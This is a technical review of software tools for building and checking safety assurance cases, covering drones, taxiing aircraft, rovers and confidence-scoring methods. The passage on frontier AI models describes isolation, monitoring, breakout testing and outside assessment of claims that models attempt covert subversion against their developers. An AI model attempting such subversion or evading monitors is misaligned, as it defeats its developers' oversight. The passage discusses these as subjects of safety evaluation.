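Resolute generates arguments from models in AADL, a language for describing the architecture of a system. An AADL model lists the processors, memories, programs and connections, and treats each program as a black box. Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014), in *Resolute*, describe how an engineer adds claims and rules to such a model. A claim is a statement with blanks, for example that other processes cannot alter the memory of process p. A rule gives one sufficient way to establish a claim:

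`memory_protected(p : process) <= (property_lookup(p, OS) = "seL4")`

Under this rule, the claim holds if the model lists seL4, a secure operating-system kernel, as the operating system for p. The claim can also hold under a second rule, which looks up every process that shares p's physical memory and requires each one to be memory-safe.

An engineer starts an argument by adding a "prove" statement, which applies a claim to a particular component. Resolute searches for rules that establish the claim, then for rules that establish the claims those rules depend on, and so on. The resulting proof becomes the argument. If five processes share a memory, the second rule produces five smaller claims, and the next run produces a sixth if an engineer adds another process.

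Gacek and colleagues tried this on a quadcopter drone in a cyber-security research programme. One claim was that the motor controller receives messages only from the ground station. Resolute traced the controller's incoming connections back to their sources and checked that every command had passed through a decryption component. Under the same rules, the claim held for one version of the model but failed for another, which included a safety controller that could send commands without decryption.

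The team then moved the argument from this simplified model to the real one, which had seven times as many software components and more than 7,000 lines of AADL. The flight software itself had more than 50,000 lines of C. Very few rules needed changing. The main problem was that the original rules for tracing messages could not handle loops in the real system's data flow, so the team wrote more sophisticated ones.

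In that case the old reasoning visibly stopped working when the design changed, but other changes would go undetected. The drone's argument includes the claim that only the ground station can send messages that pass decryption. If someone stole the key, this claim would be false, but the AADL model would not change and the argument would still pass.

Resolute treats the model as a complete list of what exists, so omissions can help a claim pass. If nobody has recorded which memory a process uses, the rule about shared memory succeeds because it finds no neighbours to check. The same happens if an engineer leaves a connection to the motor controller out of the model. Resolute does, sensibly, never treat its failure to prove a claim as proof of the opposite.

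Gacek and colleagues acknowledge that users can write any rules they like, so Resolute can guarantee only that the argument follows from those rules, and experts still have to review it. The 2014 version also had no dedicated place for assumptions or context, so a reviewer might not see the conditions under which a rule makes sense.

### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

Collins Aerospace later used Resolute for an aircraft that taxis with the help of a neural network, in a demonstration built on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The problem is much like the one to which Denney and Pai applied AdvoCATE. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that, because nobody can yet rule out unexpected behavior in the network, the design surrounds it with conventional software that keeps such behavior from causing harm.

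Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. One adds up velocity measurements from satellite navigation. Another finds the centreline in images by conventional edge and pattern detection. The third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors and is used when the other two are unavailable. A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager uses it to command the aircraft to taxi at normal speed, slow down or halt. A further monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, so that the aircraft can resume taxiing after a temporary intervention. The team generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

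For the demonstration, the team deliberately used a poorly trained network that had learned only from morning images, and the aircraft taxied at 4 pm. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. In another run, a network trained only on afternoon images operated at noon, and the system slowed or halted the aircraft based on its predicted position. Cofer does not report the number of runs, the position errors or the number of unnecessary stops. The demonstration shows that the monitors can keep the aircraft safe despite a poorly trained network in a few chosen conditions, but it provides little evidence of how often they would fail to do so.

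The demonstration also tests the monitors much more than the argument. The Resolute argument concerns the architecture, with branches on the diversity of the monitors, the correctness of the selector and manager, and the response when something goes wrong. Replacing a good network with a bad one changes none of this, because the system is deliberately designed so that safety does not depend on the network. A rule could fail if an engineer removed a monitor from the model, but the demonstration did not try this.

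The three monitors are not fully independent. The satellite monitor needs a starting position, and the vision monitor resets it. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. An error in the vision monitor could therefore spread to the other two. If an AADL model included these connections, an engineer could write a Resolute rule to search for the problem. Without such a rule, an argument that relies on three diverse monitors could pass.

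The team also exported its argument to AdvoCATE. A finished Resolute argument no longer depends on the model that produced it, which suits an assessor who wants a fixed document. But the exported copy will not reflect later changes to the design unless someone regenerates and re-exports it.

### ACG and its store of evidence

Resolute needs a person to write the rules that break each claim down. The assurance case generation (ACG) tool instead uses the dependencies between a system's components. Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*, describe three steps:

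1. Collect the design models and build an evidence store. Each entry links a claim about one component to the type of evidence for it and the assumptions under which it holds.
2. Turn the certification requirement into a precise top-level claim. A person does this.
3. Break the claim down repeatedly. The tool looks in the store for evidence that would "seal" a claim. If it finds none, it expands the claim into claims about the components on which that function depends. A "link" operation saves finished branches for reuse.

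If the tool reaches a claim that it can neither support nor break down into subclaims, it marks the claim as orphaned and stops. An engineer who withdrew a faulty test report would therefore see which part of the argument had depended on it.

The case study is an emergency-braking system for DeepNNCar, a remote-control car with a camera, a laser scanner (lidar) and a neural network that steers it. The car follows another around an indoor track and must keep a minimum distance from it. The evidence store has 14 entries. The tool first breaks the braking claim into claims about detecting the car in front, measuring its distance and applying the brakes. It then works down through the components, and after six iterations every branch of the argument ends in evidence.

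Following dependencies in this way ensures that the argument includes every component the design model lists for a function, but not that the components can do the job together. According to the evidence store, the lidar measures distances up to 12 metres, but the detector recognises a car only between 0.1 and 1 metre away. If the minimum safe distance were 2 metres, the detector could not recognise the leading car in time. The tool would still generate the same argument, because the braking function would depend on the same components.

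People also decide what goes into the store. The developer has to judge whether evidence is sufficient and state the conditions under which it is valid. In the tests, the camera worked best in light of 800 to 1,000 lumens, but the corresponding entry assumes only more than 100. A lenient entry like this makes it easier to produce an argument that looks complete.

ACG attaches a confidence score to the evidence. An expert breaks the evidence for a component into attributes and scores each one. For the lidar, precision gets 0.8 at distances up to 3 metres and 0.5 between 6 and 12 metres, and the choice of programming language gets 0.8 for C++ and 0.5 for Python. A formula then combines the scores, using weights the expert chooses by intuition. A claim that needs all the claims beneath it receives the lowest of their scores, while a claim that needs only one of them receives the highest.

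Apart from the general objections to such scores, the example misapplies its own rule. It divides the braking claim into two situations, one where the leading car is stationary and one where it is moving. Ramakrishna and colleagues say the claim needs sufficient evidence in both, but they join the two with "or". If the scores were 0.9 for a stationary car and 0.2 for a moving one, the system as a whole would get 0.9 instead of the 0.2 it would get with "and". Regenerating the argument would repeat this mistake every time.

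The work was also at an early stage. People still calculated the scores by hand, and the team had not yet integrated the tool's components. The paper predicts that automation will reduce cost and speed up the process, but it reports no timings, and the prediction remains untested.

### The Evidential Tool Bus and a self-parking car

Regenerating a whole argument after every change can take a lot of computing time if the evidence comes from long simulations. The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) records which claims depend on which inputs and, after a change, repeats only the affected work. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir et al., 2024) applies ETB to an automated valet parking system, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off zone to a free space. A learned object detector triggers the emergency brake when it recognises an obstacle.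 The main requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while moving.

The team wrote the argument as rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. A goal holds if all the goals in its rule hold, and the lowest goals call outside tools to produce evidence. Every rule also names the data that each goal uses or produces, such as requirements, data sets and test reports. ETB uses this information to work out the effects of a change.

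When the requirements change, as in the paper's example, ETB always re-runs the four goals that use them directly: the top goal, the goal about the requirements, and the goals beneath it for validating the requirements and translating them into formal specifications. The goals about the components and the whole system use only the translated specifications, so ETB can skip them if the new translation is the same as the old one. A change of wording therefore need not trigger new simulations.

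Retraining the object detector is one of the team's main reasons for wanting continuous maintenance, but the paper does not work through an example. By the same logic, a new data set would trigger the top goal and the goals about component safety and the detector. But the system tests receive the system as a file path, which would not change if a retrained network replaced the old one at the same location. The paper does not explain how ETB would detect that the tests need repeating.

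The case study connects only one tool, OpenSBT, which runs a simulator and searches for situations in which the car fails. It outputs a list of the failing scenarios and recordings of them. The paper prints the small program that connects OpenSBT to ETB, which runs the tests, saves the output and records the claim as established without checking whether the tests found any failures. As printed, the program would support the goal of a safe system even if the search found ten collisions.

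The same program also reads the requirements file a second time where it should read the description of the operating conditions. ETB would correctly repeat the tests after a change in those conditions, but the tests would not use the new description. Both problems may be slips in a simplified listing, but either could go unnoticed in a real project because ETB would report fresh evidence for every claim.

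Sorokin and colleagues say they did not establish the validity of individual claims, for example how likely OpenSBT is to have missed a failure. They also note that people must write and validate the Datalog rules by hand, which is manageable for a simple argument but harder for a comprehensive one. The paper gives no timings, so it is unclear how much work the selective re-checking saves.

### ACCESS and checks attached to the evidence

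*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a development method of the same name, in which engineers write the argument themselves and attach small programs to the evidence it cites. In the supporting tool, ACME, a piece of evidence can include a file's location and a rule about the file's contents. When the user evaluates the argument, ACME opens the files, runs the rules and marks whatever fails. This is much more than the AMLAS tool does, which only links to files.

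The main example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that does maintenance work in an enclosed pond. One file is a spreadsheet of the ways in which parts of a sensor's power supply can fail. The rule calculates what share of the total failure rate comes from faults that are harmless or caught by a safety mechanism:

1 − (rate of dangerous faults that nothing catches ÷ total failure rate of safety-related parts)

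In the published part of the spreadsheet, the safety-related parts have a total failure rate of 129 per billion hours, of which 8.5 are dangerous and undetected. The other failures make up 0.934 of the total, which exceeds the required 0.9, so the evidence passes.

The margin depends heavily on one entry. The microcontroller's memory fails 100 times per billion hours, but an engineer has recorded that error correction catches 99 per cent of these failures. If it caught only 90 per cent, the result would be 0.864 and the evidence would fail. ACME would immediately detect a correction to the figure in the spreadsheet, but it would not prompt anyone to check whether 99 per cent was right.

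Another rule inspects a state machine, a diagram of the vehicle's operating modes and the conditions for switching between them. The vehicle should switch to a cautious mode when it gets close to an obstacle. According to the text, the rule checks transitions t4, t5 and t6, but the printed rule retrieves t4, t6 and t7. As with ETB, the checking code can contain mistakes, and a reviewer reading the argument has little reason to inspect that code.

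ACME can also send a proof to Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The vehicle's argument cites a proof that the state machine can never reach a state with no possible next step. When Wei and colleagues deliberately introduced an error, ACME marked the evidence as faulty. This check is valuable because a small change to a state machine can invalidate a proof in ways a person would easily miss. But the proof is about the state machine diagram, and the claim that the vehicle's software behaves like the diagram had no support yet.

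The tool can continue checking while the system is in operation. In simulation, it tested every 50 milliseconds whether readings about obstacles were within fixed ranges, such as 50 metres in either direction. Wei and colleagues argue that this can detect random hardware faults. It would detect a sensor that reported an obstacle 500 metres away, but not one that never reported anything, because the stored values start at zero, which is within every range, and the rule ignores the time of the reading.

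ACCESS is the only one of these projects that measured working time. Three engineers of similar experience each developed an argument for the same power supply unit, and Wei and colleagues recorded the minutes:

| Work | By hand | With modelling tools | With ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, design and drafting the argument | 125 | 86 | 79 |
| Verifying the models and evaluating the argument | 380 | 99 | 4 |
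| Setting up and running checks for use in operation | Not done | 77 | 4 |
| Total | 505 | 262 | 87 |

For a larger navigation unit, the totals were 1,143, 502 and 105 minutes. For each unit, the arguments were similar in size, with about 100 elements for the power supply and 230 to 250 for the navigation unit.

Each condition had one engineer, so differences between the engineers could explain some of the gap. Nobody measured whether the arguments were equally good. Four minutes seems too little time to model the unit's behaviour, write rules about it and evaluate the results, so the figure may include little more than running the checks. Even so, the pattern is plausible. ACME saved hardly any time on planning and drafting, and nearly all its advantage over ordinary modelling tools came from the repetitive work of checking.

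Evaluation was quick at realistic sizes, taking 4.1 seconds for the largest collection of models from the two projects, which had 5,689 elements. A much larger artificial collection exceeded the computer's memory. Even the smallest collection, with 109 elements, took 0.1 seconds. That is twice the 50-millisecond interval between checks during operation, so a vehicle could probably re-check only a small part of its argument that often.

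### Monitors for NASA's Troupe rovers

NASA's Troupe project is developing a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues use AdvoCATE's risk model to decide what a rover should monitor in operation, then generate the monitoring software.

One analysis starts from a bow-tie diagram of the hazard that a rover misjudges its position. A Kalman filter, which combines successive noisy measurements into a better estimate, should control this hazard, but large false readings can distort its estimate. Two further controls look for such readings. One compares positions with a fixed threshold, and the other uses data such as the rover's speed and heading to recognise impossible movements. The initial estimate was that the controls would catch 99 per cent of the large false readings.

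The engineers write requirements for the controls in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English with an exact meaning. One requirement is that if the quality of the position signal becomes critical, it must improve to low within one second. FRET translates this into a logical formula about events over time. Two other tools, Copilot and R2U2, turn such formulas into monitors. Copilot, with a companion program, generates C code and a proof that the code matches its specification. R2U2 evaluates the formulas in a separate application that reads the rover's internal messages, so the control software doesn't have to change. Both send their results to the ground station, where operators see them on a screen.

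The team tested the monitors on one rover for a few minutes. The rover stood still on a table for the first minute, and then someone moved it around, off the table and back. Copilot's monitor recorded violations when the position and speed estimates became unreasonable. The signal quality fell below its optimal level during some movements but became critical only at startup.

The test shows that the chain from diagram to screen works, but it provides little evidence for the 99 per cent estimate, because the monitor can't count the errors it misses. To measure the share of errors it catches, the team would need an independent record of the rover's true position.

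Even a formula that translates a requirement perfectly can miss violations when the data arrive too slowly. R2U2 runs once a second, and the requirement about signal quality also has a limit of one second. If the signal became critical just after one check and recovered just before the check two seconds later, it would have been critical for almost two seconds. R2U2 would receive only one bad sample followed by a good one, and could report that the signal had recovered in time.

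Sljivo and colleagues plan to connect AdvoCATE to the ground station so that the measurements appear in the assurance case. Until then, an operator who sees repeated violations has to work out which claims they undermine and tell whoever maintains the argument.

### Frontier AI models

Outdated arguments are an even greater problem for developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because each round of training produces a different model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The argument has to change between these stages because the safeguards change. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it. As the model gains wider access, more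 depends on its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out of their isolation, which produces new evidence as models become more capable. In describing its reviews, OpenAI mentions an internal advisory group and a board committee but no software that rebuilds or re-checks the argument, though it may use some.

OpenAI has also agreed to outside assessments that it says will complement its safety cases, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers. One claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Tools like those above could check this claim against the monitoring logs every day and mark it as false if the logs recorded an attempt. They would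 not catch an attempt that the monitors missed, so the check depends on a second claim, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Apollo will also examine whether training gave the model an incentive for subversion. A tool could flag that claim for review whenever the training changed, but someone would have to study the new training to decide whether the claim was still true.

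## Checking logic and scoring confidence

The tools in the previous section can show that a claim has lost its evidence, but most of them don't check whether that evidence was sufficient to begin with. A machine can check this only if someone first writes the claims unambiguously.

### A list of hazards and a missing premise

Suppose an argument concludes that all hazards of a drone's battery are mitigated, because the engineers have mitigated every hazard on their list. If L stands for the list, the argument has one premise and one conclusion:

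- Premise: for every h, if h is in L, then h is mitigated.
- Conclusion: for every h, if h is a hazard, then h is mitigated.

A logic program tests the step by assuming that the premise is true and the conclusion false, then searching for a situation that fits both. Here it finds one easily. The list contains short circuits and thermal runaway, the engineers have mitigated both, and a third hazard, such as water in a connector, is neither listed nor mitigated. The conclusion therefore does not follow. It does follow with a second premise:

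- For every h, if h is a hazard, then h is in L.

Now no counterexample exists. An argument of this kind, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, is deductive.

The program has shown that the argument needs a complete list of hazards, which is useful because authors often leave this premise unstated. It cannot show that the list is complete. Most safety arguments claim only that the engineers looked for hazards adequately, which makes the conclusion likely but not certain. Strengthening that claim to "all hazards have been identified" makes the step deductive, but Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that this only moves the uncertainty into the premise.

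### Assurance 2.0 and CLARISSA

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI built a method around such premises. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends making reasoning deductive wherever possible and actively searching for defeaters. The method uses claims, arguments and evidence in the style of Adelard's notation. A step can also have a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one.

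When a claim is divided by hazard, the sideclaim is that the parts are separate and complete, and it needs its own support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, note that even two hazards need at least three branches: one for each hazard alone and one for both together. Creating only one branch per hazard would leave out the combined case.

Before accepting a case, assessors must resolve every defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. They must also judge that no credible new information would change their verdict, a standard Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility. No program can confirm this, because it has only the information people gave it.

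CLARISSA, a toolset developed by Honeywell, Adelard, SRI and several universities with DARPA funding, automates some of the checking. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues describe how it works in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). The assurance case's author labels each node with an object, a property and an environment. For example, in the claim that the ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment, the object is the software and the property is fitness for purpose. An add-in to Adelard's ASCE editor then exports the argument as a logic program, in which evidence becomes facts, argument steps become rules and the top claim becomes a query.

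The reasoning program s(CASP) works backwards from the query to the facts. If it cannot establish the top claim, the user runs the opposite query and gets an explanation, such as an unresolved defeater. Users can also write rules for other faults:

- Consistency rules list properties that one object cannot have together, such as having no vulnerabilities and having residual security risks.
- Adequacy rules list what a claim needs. A claim about requirements testing, for instance, needs evidence that the tests covered the requirements and passed.
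- Completeness rules require every object of a certain type to have a property.
- Compatibility rules find reusable argument fragments that do not belong together, such as fragments written for different aviation assurance levels.

### What CLARISSA found in the ArduCopter case

The example is an argument that ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, can carry out autonomous surveillance missions safely and securely. Murugesan and colleagues wrote a rule that every assessment of the system must be complete. s(CASP) reported that the argument did not establish this for the security assessment.

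This finding is useful but modest, because the assessment may have been unfinished, or somebody may have finished it and forgotten to add the label. s(CASP) treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so it flags the omission, which suits a reviewer. In Resolute, by contrast, an omission from the design model can help a claim pass.

The paper also shows s(CASP) reporting that nothing establishes the software to be "innocuous", but the team created that failure deliberately in order to explain the tool's output. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases, but they do not count the errors the tool found or compare it with human reviewers.

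The published rules also show a limit of the main query. One rule concludes that the software is fit for purpose if it has three "overarching properties": it meets its intent, it is correct and it is innocuous. The sideclaim is that people have explored these properties as a means of compliance. A regulator might well object that exploring a means of compliance is different from accepting it. The query does not test whether the step is justified, because the export has already turned it into a rule and s(CASP) only applies rules.

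A successful query therefore shows that the necessary branches reach evidence and that no open defeater blocks them. Whether the smaller claims are enough depends on the adequacy rules, which people have to write. Murugesan and colleagues acknowledge that writing them takes a deep understanding of the system, but a team can reuse the rules each time the argument changes.

Labelling hundreds of nodes is tedious, so the developers have added language models to do some of it. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, had Google's Gemini Pro do a similar task, translating 285 claims from real safety cases into simple logical statements. The model changed or lost the meaning of 36 of them, or 13 per cent. In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". At that rate, an argument with 220 goals, like the Swift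 fragment, would contain about 28 altered claims, though newer models would probably do better.

Bloomfield also had the model translate the statements back into English so that people could compare them with the originals. This exposed many of the losses, but it can miss an error when the original is vague. For example, the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture" has no verb, so it could mean that the assessment is adequate or only that somebody performed it. If the author meant the second and the model chose the first, the English translation would repeat the mistake and a reader might accept it.

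### Trusta and a braking warehouse vehicle

CLARISSA accepts the steps in the diagram as rules, whereas *Trusta* tests the steps themselves. The tool represents each claim as a formula and sends it to a suitable program, such as Z3 for arithmetic or MONA for sets. For a step with premises F₁ to Fₙ and conclusion F, the program searches for a situation in which

F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ … ∧ Fₙ ∧ ¬F

is true, meaning that all the premises hold and the conclusion does not. If there is one, the step is invalid and the user sees the counterexample. In one example, the response time is the processing time plus the sending time, and the total must be less than 2 seconds. If the sending time can be as long as 1.5 seconds, the solver finds a case with 0.9 seconds of processing and 1.4 of sending, which makes 2.3.

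The main case study is a warehouse vehicle that must stop before it hits an obstacle. Its sensors detect obstacles 3 metres away, its top speed is 1 metre per second, it starts braking within 0.1 seconds, and it slows by at least 0.18 metres per second every second. In the worst case, it travels 0.1 metres before braking and 1²/(2 × 0.18) = 2.78 metres while braking. It therefore stops 12 centimetres short of the obstacle, as required.

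The paper reports that Trusta found subtle problems in industrial projects that people had missed, but it gives few examples. For the warehouse vehicle, building the argument showed that the design needs a minimum deceleration, and that the packaging and shelf need enough friction to stop the load sliding.

The formula for stopping in time assumes that the obstacle stands still, although obstacles in the paper can include people and other vehicles. Two of these vehicles meeting head-on would need up to 5.76 metres between them to stop, but they would detect each other at 3 metres. The solver would still approve the argument because the formulas don't account for moving obstacles.

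Trusta used GPT-3.5 to translate the claims into formulas. Of 20 sentences, it failed on the five broadest, including the claims that the vehicle can stop safely and that its load will not slide, so people had to formalise those themselves. For most of the others, people only had to rename variables. In one case they also changed the meaning slightly. The English claim is that the braking force on the load is less than 0.5 newtons, but the load has a mass of 1 kilogram and can decelerate at 0.5 m/s², so the force can be exactly 0.5 newtons. The final formula has "at most 0.5", which follows from those figures. The difference is harmless here because the available friction is greater than 0.5 newtons, but the solver checked a weaker claim than the one a reader sees.

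### Graydon's objection

Graydon questioned whether arguments contain enough logical errors to justify this work. He searched four digital libraries and found 20 papers that proposed or discussed some form of formal argument. None gave substantial evidence that formal argument was beneficial, or even that the problem it would solve was common. In his view, only Rushby openly acknowledged that the benefit was still a hypothesis.

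Graydon mainly distinguishes between formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy, such as using the conclusion as a premise, is an error that someone could still see after replacing all the words with meaningless symbols. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. Graydon illustrates this with a small program in the logic language Prolog. Its three premises are that the Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are next to rivers, and that a thing is next to whatever its kind is next to. From these, Prolog derives that the Desert Bank, a financial company, is next to a river. The error gets through because the program uses one symbol for both meanings of "bank", which a person would tell apart at once.

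Graydon then looked at which errors occur in practice. Greenwell and colleagues had reviewed three safety arguments and recorded 45 fallacies, including 16 uses of the wrong reasons and 10 misleading uses of language. None of the seven kinds of fallacy they found was strictly formal. A logic checker would accept, for example, a rule that software meets its deadlines if its code has been reviewed and has passed unit tests, even though neither is strong evidence about timing. Three arguments are a small sample, but the review provides direct evidence about real errors, and the proposals Graydon surveyed had almost no such evidence.

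He also lists drawbacks. Translating an argument takes time, and managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not be able to read the result. If they misunderstand how the system controls its risks, a more rigorous argument could make the system less safe.

According to Graydon, Rushby replies that machines should check whatever logic they can so that experts can spend their limited time on the rest. Theorem provers had found subtle flaws in Rushby's own formal proofs. An assessor could also remove an assumption and see which conclusions fail, which is hard to do by hand in a large argument. Graydon answers that experts cannot review only the informal parts, because a premise may be acceptable on its own but wrong for its use in the argument. For example, a measured execution time may hold only if nothing interrupts the program.

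Sideclaims work better against the errors that Greenwell and colleagues found. Of the 45 errors, four were hasty generalisations and five were omissions of key evidence. An author who has to defend the completeness of a hazard list is more likely to notice such a gap. But most of that benefit comes from having to write the sideclaim, which an author could do in a word processor.

Graydon's survey also covered AdvoCATE's patterns, and he found no evidence that people often make the errors that automatic instantiation prevents. The mislabelled hazard cause in the Swift example is slight evidence that they do.

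### What cheaper proofs would change

Proof is most useful where the subject is already formal. AutoCert's proofs are about source code, and Wei and colleagues' Isabelle proof for an underwater vehicle is about a state machine. Isabelle/SACM also represents the assurance argument inside the proof assistant, so Isabelle can check the argument's structure along with the proofs it cites. The team had planted the fault that Isabelle caught in the underwater vehicle's argument, so catching it does not show how often such faults occur in real projects.

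Graydon's objection about effort is weaker now than when he made it. AI systems can write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics in Lean, another proof assistant, and the logic in most safety arguments is far simpler. In Lean, the whole proof of the hazard example is

`fun h hh => listed h (complete h hh)`

Here `complete` is the premise that every hazard is on the list, and `listed` is the premise that everything on the list is mitigated. The proof applies `complete` and then `listed`. It takes almost no effort to write, but establishing `complete` could take a team of engineers months, and Lean would accept the proof even if the list were missing half the hazards.

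An AI system that has to finish a proof may also add a convenient premise. Lean shows such premises in the theorem's statement or among the axioms that the proof uses, but somebody has to read them and decide whether they are true of the real system. They also have to check the formal claim. Graydon quotes a formula for the claim that a drone's collision-avoidance function is correct. It appears to mean that once an obstacle comes too close, its distance does not reach zero before it is far enough away again, so a drone that missed a helicopter by a centimetre would satisfy it.

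### Turning belief into a number

Checking the logic shows whether a claim follows. Assessors also want to know how strongly to believe it, which confidence scores are meant to express. These scores differ from the taxiing aircraft's assurance measure, which estimates where the aircraft is.

Ayoub and colleagues proposed a technique based on Dempster–Shafer theory. For each piece of evidence, an assessor assigns three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the evidence is sufficient, belief that it is insufficient, and uncertainty. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reproduces an example with two hazards. Formal verification supports the claim about the first hazard, while a fault tree and test results support the claim about the second.

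| | Sufficient | Insufficient | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification (first hazard) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fault tree (second hazard) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Testing (second hazard) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fault tree and testing combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Both hazards | 0.807 | 0.106 | 0.087 |

The fourth row comes from multiplying the beliefs about the fault tree and the testing. Both sources are sufficient with weight 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. One is sufficient and the other undecided with weight 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.31, which brings the total to 0.66. The two contradict each other with weight 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19. The method discards this weight and divides by the remaining 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, which gives 0.66/0.81 = 0.815. This treats the two sources as independent. The last row is the average of the two hazards.

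### Twelve techniques and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. They first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed it in ways that should have had an obvious effect. They kept the original weights and rules, which made it harder for a technique's inventors to object that it had been misused.

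They found implausible results for nine of the 12. For two others, the papers gave no example they could reproduce. They could repeat the calculation for the last one, but its example was unsuitable for building a counterexample.

In six techniques, good evidence could hide bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway extended the example above to 21 hazards, with formal verification as the evidence for 20 and the fault tree and testing as the evidence for the last. Belief in the overall claim was 0.801. They then added an operating record that strongly contradicted the claim about the last hazard. By the technique's formula, belief in that claim falls from 0.815 to about 0.33. Belief in the overall claim falls only from 0.801 to 0.777, and the argument still passes.

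Three techniques were sensitive to how engineers divide up the hazards. With the 21 hazards and very poor evidence for one of those that relied on formal verification, belief was 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that belief fell to 0.079. The correct figure is 0.555, because the published one came from dividing the total for the three remaining hazards by 21 instead of three. The choice of categories still matters a great deal, but the corrected argument would probably pass, because Ayoub and colleagues rejected an argument only when the undecided part was large compared with belief, and here it is 0.075.

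In the hazard example, changing the confidence in the premise had little effect on the result from one of the Bayesian networks. With 85 per cent confidence that the hazard list was complete, it gave 89.5 per cent confidence that the system was safe. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9 per cent gave 90.0 per cent, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent still gave 86.4 per cent. Another technique rated a hazard log on whether its authors and checkers were independent and whether there were records of their competence. A log could therefore earn the top score even if those records showed that they were incompetent.

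The evidence for the scoring techniques was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed arguments, and the researchers used the same answers both to set up their method and to test it. In a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 agreed that another technique would make assessments more accurate, but they had only seen a presentation about it. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these scores when deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

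### The defenders' answer

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should score confidence last. In Assurance 2.0, they first resolve the defeaters and judge whether the argument is sound. A claim with strong evidence against it would fail at that stage, so averaging could never hide that evidence.

This is a good reason to review the logic first, but it means that assessors find the bad evidence themselves rather than from the score. The average can still hide a moderate weakness. If 20 hazards have 99 per cent confidence and one has 60 per cent, all weighted equally, the overall score is 97 per cent. An assessor would have to check the scores lower in the diagram to see the problem.

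Bloomfield and Rushby also no longer recommend their earlier formulas for general use. One of these adds up the doubts about the smaller claims and subtracts the total from 100 per cent, with a minimum score of zero. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a CLARISSA add-in that calculates this score and colours the nodes accordingly. A claim that rests on 100 smaller claims, each with 99 per cent confidence, scores zero. Bloomfield and Rushby also apply the formula to an example from Barrett and colleagues, in which a developer must take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The estimates are 48 per cent for detecting an attack in time, 81 per cent for then updating the safety case and 56 per cent for then taking the system offline. The formula again gives zero, while multiplying the probabilities gives 22 per cent. Multiplying is correct here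 because each step depends on the one before.

The new method's formula depends on how the smaller claims are related. For separate hazards, it averages their scores, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. This can solve the problem of arbitrary categories, because splitting a hazard in ten also splits its weight. If two methods independently support the same claim, the formula multiplies the doubts. The combined confidence is then multiplied by confidence in the sideclaim. In the hazard-list example, 90 per cent confidence in the smaller claims and 85 per cent in the list's completeness give 76.5 per cent confidence in the system. If there is almost no confidence in the list, there is almost none in the system.

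Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim can also lower the score when evidence is added. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and that static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90 per cent. The doubts are 5 and 10 per cent, and their product is 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. Multiplying this by 90 per cent confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are independent gives a final score of 89.5 per cent. This is lower than the 95 per cent for testing alone, though Bloomfield and Rushby comment that the second method adds little in this case. The developer could therefore raise the score by deleting the static analysis, yet testing would still justify 95 per cent even if the two methods overlapped completely.

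For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network built by hand. Their example concerns software tests and the test oracle, which decides whether each test has passed. They report a 33 per cent chance that incorrect software passes, falling to 13 per cent if the developer first makes sure that the specification is testable. The probabilities printed in the paper give about 14 and 8 per cent. The reported results match a chance of about 86 per cent that a faulty oracle passes incorrect software, but the printed table gives 30 per cent. Both sets of results support improving the specification, but the reported 33 per cent is more than twice the risk calculated from the printed probabilities.

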